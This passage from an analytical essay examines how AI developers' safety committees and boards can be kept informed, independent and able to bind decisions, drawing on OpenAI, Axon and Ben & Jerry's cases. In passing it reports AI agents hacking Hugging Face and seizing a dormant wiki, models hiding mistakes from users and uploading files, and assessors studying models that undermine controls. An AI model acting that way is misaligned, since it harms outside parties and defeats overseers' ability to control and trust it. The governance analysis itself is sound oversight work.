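Fried and Reiter draw almost the opposite lesson, that boards like this one have too much protection. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

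Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them. A company also cannot reward them for doing the job well, because nobody can measure a goal like benefiting humanity the way they can measure profit. Such guardians may harm investors and also set back their own mission, a danger Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

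Directors' attempts to act on a company's mission may have backfired in two cases. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop selling the ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, but Avi Zinger, the company's Israeli licensee, ended up with permanent rights to sell it there. Meanwhile, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, then Ben & Jerry's parent company, including $111 million of shares held by New York. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 apparently acted at least partly out of concern for safety, but about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave. After Altman returned, some of the most safety-minded researchers left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

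The danger is real, but two cases are very little evidence, and the harm to Unilever is hard to measure. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but Fried and Reiter note that it also published disappointing results then. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The same facts also support the explanation that both boards lost because others could bypass them. Unilever transferred the Israeli business despite the board's objections, and OpenAI's employees and investors could threaten to take the company's value elsewhere. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. With more power, those directors might have achieved their aim, though probably at an even higher cost to investors.

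How much that cost matters depends on the mission. Losing billions over where to sell ice cream seems hard to justify, but the same loss might be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could be a major threat and don't know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. They add that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little, because competitors without them will take up whatever the guarded companies give up for safety. That is a serious argument for regulating the whole industry, but it is not a reason to think chief executives are better judges of their own decisions.

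### Limited powers, fixed terms and outside review

An organization can guard against the dangers of an unaccountable review body without giving the chief executive power over it. It can limit what the body may do and how long its members serve, and have someone else decide whether the body has gone too far.

Limited powers would probably have helped at Ben & Jerry's. The agreement let the social mission "evolve" as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history, which left its scope open to dispute. Fried and Reiter think the Israel decision fell outside the mission, because the company had historically prioritized matters like sustainability, charity and ingredients, and its articles described the mission as nonpartisan. The board thought the decision fell within it. A safety body could have a much narrower power, such as delaying the release of a model for up to 90 days if its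 tests show a listed danger. It would have no say over the company's politics and could not dismiss the chief executive.

Nobody can list every danger in advance, so a body with narrow powers may be unable to act on a danger its mandate doesn't list. The company could let the body act on such a danger for a week or two while someone outside the company decides whether it is serious enough for the body to continue.

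Fixed terms make it possible to replace members who do the job badly without giving anyone the power to dismiss them for a particular decision. The company has to set the terms before the members start. A nine-year limit would have been unremarkable in 2000, but Magnum introduced one in 2025 and counted past service, so it already knew which members it would remove.

Outside review means that someone neither side controls settles disputes about the body's powers. In the Ben & Jerry's conflict, for example, the 2022 settlement let Mittal choose charities to receive money from Unilever, which could refuse consent only if the refusal was reasonable. The two sides disagreed about her choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator decided that Unilever had acted reasonably. The ruling settled that dispute but not the wider conflict. An AI developer would need an arbitrator who could rule within days.

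Fried prefers to give investors the final word. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Anthropic's arrangement is workable because investors can end the trust by a supermajority, so the guardians "can't go too far". This makes the guardians accountable, but to people who lose money when a release is late. Fried and Reiter accept in their paper that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. An arbitrator with no shares in the company could stop a reckless body but would not have this financial reason to stop a cautious one.

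### What current rules require

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains some requirements for internal oversight. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories must make clear who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. They can assign oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must also promote a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk, and must not retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities.

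These measures would make it harder to deprive a safety committee of staff or information. But they would still let a company abolish the committee and give its work to someone else, and let the chief executive choose its members. They are mainly useful for this check because they create a record. A signatory's safety framework has to describe how it divides these responsibilities, and the signatory must give updates to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming them. The regulator should therefore notice a reorganisation that the public might miss.

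The White House accord of September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed, also provides for a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so in practice it offers about as much protection as a company policy, even though it resembles an agreement with a public authority, which is near the top of the ranking. A signatory that created its committee by board resolution could dissolve it by another resolution, and the government could complain but could not sue to stop it.

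## Checking what the body is told and whether staff can reach it

A committee whose members have secure seats, no ties to the chief executive and a protected mandate will still approve a dangerous release if it never learns of the danger. A chief executive who controls what the members are told can therefore get their approval without outvoting or replacing them.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the safety staff give a new model 2,000 test tasks, and it goes beyond its instructions in 40 of them. A manager can truthfully tell the committee that the model followed its instructions 98% of the time. But if all 40 failures came from the 100 tasks in which the model had internet access, it failed in 40% of the tasks where a failure could do the most harm. Members who see only the summary have no reason to ask about those 100 tasks.

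### What to look for

The committee's charter may answer some of these questions, and an outsider will have to ask the members about the rest:

- Who writes the briefing. If product managers write it, or edit the safety team's draft, members see the risk as the product managers see it. It is better for the safety team to send its own version and for management to attach comments.
- How long before the decision it arrives. Members who get a 200-page report the evening before a vote will read the summary and trust it. A minimum period of, say, ten working days prevents this, provided that only the committee can shorten it.
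- Whether members can see raw test results. These should include tests that staff abandoned or ran again, since a team that repeats a test until the model passes can report a pass.
- Whether the committee has its own staff and advisers. Part-time directors can't read thousands of test records themselves, and an analyst on loan from a product team will go back to that team afterwards.
- Whether members can question employees without management present. An engineer is unlikely to contradict the chief executive to their face. Members should also choose whom they question, or they will meet only the people management trusts to reassure them.
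- Whether employees can approach members without asking anyone's permission.

An evaluator can ask each member to name an important fact they learned from an employee that was missing from the briefings. A member who can't name one after two years has either had unusually frank briefings or depends on them completely.

Directors of a Delaware company have a legal right to inspect its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and can ask the Court of Chancery to enforce it. But they have to know what to ask for, the company may dispute whether test logs count as records, and the decision may well be made before a lawsuit ends. Members of an advisory council who are not directors don't have this right.

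### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it complained about his candour but gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave some in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman hadn't told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the board could not tell how well those processes worked.

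Toner was not under oath. Altman said he significantly disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That finding concerns the board's motives, so it doesn't settle whether the directors had received accurate information.

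Former directors have since made the general accusation under oath, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. They testified that Altman had misled them, as Gioino reports. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but it was deciding his claims against OpenAI, so the verdict doesn't show that the former directors were wrong about what Altman told them. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a podcast interview because lying under oath is a crime, but directors who dismissed a chief executive have a reason to remember events in a way that justifies the dismissal.

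The claim about safety processes matters most for judging an escalation body. If Toner is right, the directors were trying to supervise Altman on safety using information that came from him. If Altman is right, they misunderstood what he told them. Either way, regular private meetings with the safety staff would have given them a second account to compare with his.

### Why a chief executive might tell a tough board less

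Some economists would object that a tougher board may learn less. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued that directors can advise a chief executive only if they know what is going on, and that chief executives will share less with directors likely to use the information against them. They concluded that a board that supervises less strictly can be better for shareholders.

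Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, extend this argument to chief executives who can ask an AI system for advice. Their model works as follows, with some of the symbols simplified:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. This sets the probability *π* that it is tough enough to replace a chief executive whom it knows to be weak.
2. The chief executive finds a possible deal, tries to assess it, and discovers whether he or she has got it right. The board doesn't yet know that the deal exists.
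3. A chief executive who got it wrong can ask the board for help, which succeeds with probability *h*. Success earns the chief executive a bonus *w*.
4. Asking for help reveals the failure. A tough board then dismisses the chief executive, who loses *B*, the personal benefit of keeping the job.

Asking for help is worth *hw* + (1 − *π*)*B* to the chief executive and keeping quiet is worth *B*, so the chief executive will ask only if *π* is at most *hw*/*B*. Shareholders who want the board to hear about problems have to accept a board at least that lenient, even though it will sometimes keep a chief executive it should replace.

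If an AI system can solve the problem with probability *a*, and nobody else finds out that the chief executive used it, keeping quiet is worth *aw* + *B* and the limit on *π* falls to (*h* − *a*)*w*/*B*. The board then has to be even more lenient for the chief executive to tell it anything. With the numbers behind Ferreira and Li's graphs, the best value of *π* for shareholders is 50% without AI. It drops to about 28% if AI can solve a fifth of the problems that defeat the chief executive, partly because the best bonus also falls. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies.

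AI that makes the chief executive better at the job has a similar effect, for a different reason. The company can motivate a more capable chief executive with a smaller bonus. But a smaller bonus leaves the chief executive with less to gain from the board's help, so the board must be more lenient for the chief executive to ask for it. Giving directors AI as well only partly offsets this, unless it improves their work much more than the chief executive's.

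The objection is strongest for things only the chief executive knows, such as private doubts about a launch. It is much weaker for test results, which are in the company's files and which many employees have seen. In the model, the board learns of the deal only if the chief executive discloses it. But if an escalation body can read the test results directly and question the people who produced them, the chief executive can't keep it uninformed by staying silent, and the body doesn't have to be lenient in return for information.

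Such a right has to work even when the chief executive doesn't want it to. The company could give the committee's staff permanent access to the test database and bar any release until they have had that access for a fixed number of days. A chief executive could still avoid scrutiny by cancelling a worrying test before it produced a result, so the committee also needs the power to order tests and to treat a missing test as a failed one.

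The model also measures success by shareholders' gains and leaves out harm to people outside the company. A board whose leniency serves shareholders may therefore be far too lenient about a dangerous release. A company that values frank discussion between the chief executive and the board could keep a friendly board for business advice and have a stricter committee supervise safety, although this would help less if the same directors sat on both.

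### The reporting channel in California law

California's frontier AI act of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to have an internal process through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes the safety engineer in the earlier example but not a salesperson who heard about the same test.

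The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share employees' reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person.

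This gives directors information that the chief executive cannot lawfully withhold, but it may come late. A report that arrives just after one quarterly update could take three months to reach the board, long after a release planned for the following week. The exception for accused officers is also narrow. An engineer who thinks the chief executive has misjudged a risk isn't necessarily alleging wrongdoing, so the chief executive will normally see the report. Anonymity offers the engineer little protection if only three people ran the test it describes.

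OpenAI lets more people report than the act requires. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), all employees, interns and contractors can take a safety concern to the compliance team or to an anonymous line that the same team runs. The team consults experts and decides what happens next. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision or are making it.

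This last option could block the concerns that an escalation body exists to hear. The review is meant to determine whether the right people are deciding with enough information. Suppose the chief executive has read the test results, consulted everyone and still decided to release the model, and the engineer objects that the decision is wrong. The compliance team could follow the policy faithfully and close the case, because the right person decided with enough information.

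Under the policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no comparable deadline for a safety concern, but promises to tell the employee when the review ends. An outsider should ask who appoints and can dismiss the head of compliance, since that person's team decides which concerns go further. This would matter less if OpenAI sent the committee a copy of every safety concern on the day it arrived.

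### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

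The following week Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They ask the company to make sure people can still monitor its models' reasoning, to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. They warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

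The three report different reasons for their dismissals. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say she had been given access for recruiting work, had asked to have it removed, and reported the matter within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

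OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told the American radio network NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says OpenAI later referred to a bigger breach of trust without explaining it, and that the *Wall Street Journal* traced the dismissals to an investigation into leaks. The researchers deny giving the press a story about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

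Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed them and gave their handling of information as the reason. The two sides disagree about whether they broke the rules in force at the time, and whether that was the real reason. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without OpenAI's evidence, which it has not published, perhaps because doing so would reveal confidential information about the employees or its models.

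According to the letter, Balesni had been discussing his work on commitments between companies with board members and senior executives, so the case doesn't show that staff were unable to reach the board. But it does raise the question of what the Safety and Security Committee knew about the dismissals. The committee depends on people like those dismissed for its information, so it should have learned beforehand of the plan to dismiss them, seen the evidence and heard their side. The replies that KJZZ reports came from the company and the unnamed research leader, not from the committee. If the committee heard only management's account, management controlled what it knew about the dismissals as well.

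The dismissals could also discourage other staff even if they were justified. Wang wrote that the message to those who remain is "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She has an obvious interest in saying so, but colleagues who don't know which act led to the three dismissals can't be sure how to avoid being dismissed themselves. OpenAI's policy protects employees who report concerns to public authorities, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. METR is not a public authority, so an employee who works with it needs clear written permission for what they share. A company could also require its safety committee to approve the dismissal of any safety researcher, which would give the committee a reason to hear both sides.

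### Reporting incidents from inside the company

On 16 September, two weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The safety and alignment teams investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and consider whether to make it public.

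OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no deadline for complex cases, which may involve a wider safety review or notifying outsiders. Investigators can't know in advance how long a difficult inquiry will take, but these are the cases a committee most needs to know about early. The company could tell the committee as soon as an investigation starts, before it is ready to tell the public.

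The first six reports covered model behaviour such as hiding mistakes from users and uploading files to the internet in order to cite them. OpenAI cautioned that individual reports don't show how often such behaviour happens. A committee would also want to know the frequency, because a release decision may depend on whether a model hides a mistake once in a hundred tasks or once in a million.

The framework followed criticism of OpenAI's silence. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. That is an explanation for not telling the public, but it would be a poor reason for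 not telling the directors, who can keep information confidential and need to know about such behaviour because it is repeated.

In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and his count may include events OpenAI would classify differently. It would still be worth finding out how many of the 80 the Safety and Security Committee had heard about, and whether it heard about them before the press did.

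### Outside assessors and their limits

Outsiders who work inside a company can give a committee information that doesn't come through the chief executive. On 12 September Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

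Each organisation has a limited task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers examine the inner workings of models during training.

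The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can learn. In many cases it approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so the employee can't rely on speaking to them in confidence. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

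The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that it was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It also told NPR (in a report republished by Boise State Public Radio) that the assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and request company statements about things they learn informally. This helps, but assessors who have to ask OpenAI for an interview reveal whom they want to question.

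Apollo has better terms for publishing than METR had. When METR (2026) evaluated an earlier model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Under the new agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

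These restrictions make much less sense for a report to directors, who must already keep the company's secrets, than for a public report, where a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers or competitors. OpenAI could let the assessors send the Safety and Security Committee all their findings, including anything they learned from employees in confidence, and let the committee call the assessors in without management. It would also help if the committee, rather than management, approved the list of people the assessors may interview.

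## Checking whether its decisions bind and would hold under pressure

A committee can learn of a danger in time and vote against a release, but still fail to prevent the release. The rules may let the chief executive ignore the vote, or the vote may be formally binding but the members may have to reverse it once staff and investors object. An outsider can check the rules by reading the company's documents, but has to judge from past cases whether the members would stand by their decision under pressure.

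### Five powers

| Power | What the members can do | What the chief executive can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Give an opinion | Release the model without replying |
| Demand written reasons | Make the chief executive explain a decision to go against their advice | Release the model after writing the explanation |
| Delay | Hold the release for a fixed time | Release the model when the time is up |
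| Veto | Stop the release | Change the model and ask again, or appeal to anyone who can overrule the members |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Put someone else in charge | Campaign to come back |

The power to demand written reasons is more useful than it looks. If the safety team finds that a model goes beyond its instructions, for example, the chief executive may struggle to justify in writing why they accept the risk. But the explanation has to go to someone who can act on it before the release, such as the full board.

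The strength of a power to delay depends on its wording. It amounts to a veto if the members can renew the delay as often as they like, but only to a right to comment if the chief executive can cut the delay short.

The power to dismiss the chief executive is the most drastic, but other powers are often more useful. Dismissal doesn't stop a release by itself, because the successor may go ahead anyway, and members may hesitate to dismiss a chief executive over a single model.

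### Limits in the small print

An outsider should ask who can override the body, whatever power it has. A full board can usually overrule its own committee, which is reasonable if the chief executive has no vote and the directors must record their reasons. If the chief executive can declare an emergency and go ahead without the members' approval, they can veto a decision only when the chief executive chooses not to declare one.

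The power should also cover training and internal use, because a model can do damage before it is released. OpenAI itself was running the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a veto over public releases would not have applied to them. Members whose power begins at release also consider the model at a bad time, when the company has already spent the money and perhaps announced a date.

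Finally, members need the power to act on their own initiative, which the board committee in the five-node example lacked. They should be able to reopen a case after a model's release and order the company to withdraw it, since some dangers appear only once many people use it.

### What happens if the members say nothing

A company can make a release wait until the reviewers approve it, or let it proceed unless they object. American law requires drug makers to wait for the regulator's approval, but it usually lets companies complete a large merger after a waiting period unless the government acts.

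Suppose the chief executive tells a five-member body at 9 a.m. on Monday that a new model will be released at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The members need five days to read the test results, question the staff, have one test repeated and vote. If all five vote against the release, their decision will come at 9 a.m. on Saturday, two days after the planned release.

Suppose a model is due for release two days before the members vote, and they vote against it. If the release proceeds unless they object, customers will have been using the model for two days by then. The company might withdraw it, but it can't undo what people have done with it, and if it published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, others will have copies. If the release has to wait for approval, the same members casting the same votes on the same evidence would prevent it. If they had voted for the release, waiting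 for approval would have delayed it by two days.

More generally, suppose the company gives *n* days' notice and a review takes *r* days. If the body can stop a release only by objecting in time, it can't finish its review soon enough whenever *r* is larger than *n*. If the release needs the body's approval, it is delayed by *r* − *n* days instead. The chief executive usually decides how much notice to give, so treating silence as consent helps a chief executive who wants to avoid scrutiny by giving short notice. Requiring approval gives the chief executive a reason to send the file early.

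If the rules let the members object without a finding, they could object on Wednesday as a precaution and finish the review afterwards. But they would be opposing a release before they had read the evidence, which would make them look obstructive, and they could hardly do that every time.

The default can also settle a close vote. If any decision takes three votes and the members split two to two with one absent, the body can neither object nor approve. The model is then released unless the rules require the body's approval first.

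The approval rule lets members block a good release by being slow, and they never have to explain why. It would also be dangerous to make the company wait for permission to withdraw a model or tighten a safeguard. A sensible version would exempt changes that only reduce risk and give the members a deadline, say ten working days from when they receive the complete file. If they miss it, the decision should go to the directors other than the chief executive, because an automatic release would make delay advantageous again.

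### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that could only comment. Its 12 members were academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. They influenced the company for several years. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The company had also committed to consulting the board.

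In the spring of 2022, after studying the idea for more than a year, the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where they might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a trial would need.

In late May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan, to install Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to constant camera surveillance. Barrett's *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022) quotes him as writing, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality." The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board's former chair,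 Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

Nine members announced their resignation on 6 June. Since only eight had voted against the trial, at least one of the nine had presumably voted for it, which suggests that the members objected to being bypassed as well as to the drones. The same day, Axon said it was pausing the project, and Smith described his earlier announcement of it as an attempt to start a conversation (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). EFF (2022), a digital rights group, also credited the pause to people who had protested on social media.

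The pause didn't last. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities to fit robots with "less-lethal" equipment, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for the military and police. Axon had not shipped any armed drones by its 2022–2023 annual report. A new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president, had replaced the old board and would advise on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

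Axon's board improved several products while Smith, the chief executive, was willing to listen, and it told the public about plans that companies normally keep private. But it couldn't stop the announcement or hold Axon to its promise to consult the board. Members helped make the announcement embarrassing by resigning, which they could do only once, and they were no longer there to object when work resumed. The board's earlier successes wouldn't have helped an outsider predict this, because they didn't show what Smith would do when he badly wanted something the board opposed.

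### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board had much more power than Axon's. In November 2023 it governed everything OpenAI did, and its bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, held two of the six seats. The other four belonged to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, according to the board's announcement (OpenAI, 2023).

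On Friday 17 November those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was supposed to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours.

By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. The same day, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees (counts range from about 700 to 745) signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

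Investors wanted Altman back too, because his dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. The old board did get some concessions, since Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct and didn't get his own seat back until March 2024.

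Altman was somewhat involved in choosing the new directors. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit saw texts in which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed new board members. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the replacements lacked their predecessors' safety experience (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

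### The outside review and the former directors

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned the people most affected, conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

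WilmerHale ruled out product safety as a cause, but the former directors describe trust and safety as harder to separate. Toner says Altman misinformed the board about safety processes. In testimony reported by CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), she said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior", which included resistance to the board's oversight. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

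The two accounts are compatible. The directors may have thought they couldn't supervise safety under a chief executive they didn't trust, even if they weren't reacting to any particular unsafe product. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*), which is one reason the directors might have thought so. Their account is more worrying for anyone relying on such a board, because it implies that the board lost an attempt to keep its oversight working, rather than the dispute about management that the review described. The new board also hired the firm that did the review, and without the full findings, outsiders can't check how the firm separated the two motives.

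### Why the dismissal did not last

Poor preparation contributed. Sutskever said under oath that the process was "rushed" and that the board was "inexperienced". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he describes a 52-page memo he wrote for the outside directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he didn't check several of her claims with the people involved. When Nadella asked the directors for their reasons, he couldn't get clear answers. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen as chief executive, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

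But the directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". A board that consults staff, investors and a possible successor will be better prepared, but one of them will probably warn the chief executive. Still, the directors could have prepared their explanation in private and published it the day they fired Altman. Murati and Shear would at least have had an explanation to defend.

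The employees who pressed for Altman's return also had money at stake. TIME points out that their shares could have lost most of their value if the company fell apart. This probably influenced many of them, but we can't tell from a signature why someone signed. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his own shares, and said at the trial that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Employees could have signed for that reason whether they cared only about money or only about OpenAI's mission.

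Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible. Hundreds of people can't easily find new jobs in a week, but Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, who could have continued much the same work under the same leader. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. That may have been his aim, but the hiring plan would still have weakened the board, because its decision could stand only if the company survived, and OpenAI's largest investor was ready to take on the people who made the company valuable.

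Finally, many employees were loyal to Altman, or thought it wise to appear loyal. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner has said that some staff feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Murati's case suggests that people also had reasons other than loyalty to support him. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)), yet she worked for his return.

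These possible causes are hard to separate because they all affected the same people during the same five days. Of these, a board has the most control over its preparation. With a convincing public explanation, the directors might have persuaded some employees to wait, and Microsoft might have hesitated to side with Altman. But employees would still have held shares and been able to take jobs at Microsoft. Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances, but not enough to make success likely.

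The directors' position was clearest in a meeting that Sutskever recalled in his deposition. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She may have been right in principle, since a charity devoted to safe AI might do better to close than to build something dangerous. But the board needed employees who agreed with her, and Sutskever himself didn't.

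OpenAI's board could legally dismiss its chief executive, but staff, investors and Altman himself got the decision reversed within five days. The reversal doesn't settle whether the dismissal was right. Some people regard Altman's return as the correction of a mistake, and Sutskever came to regret his part, but the same pressure could probably reverse a good decision too. This is one case, and the board handled it badly, so it doesn't prove that no board can control a popular chief executive.

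### What to look for beforehand

An outsider can look for several things that would help a body's decision survive:

- **Published reasons.** The rules should require the members to explain a refusal or dismissal on the day, in enough detail for a doubtful employee to judge it. They can leave out secrets, but not everything else.
- **A successor plan.** If the members can dismiss the chief executive, they should know who will take over, and that person should have seen the evidence and accepted the reasons. OpenAI's board chose two interim chief executives in three days, and neither defended its decision.
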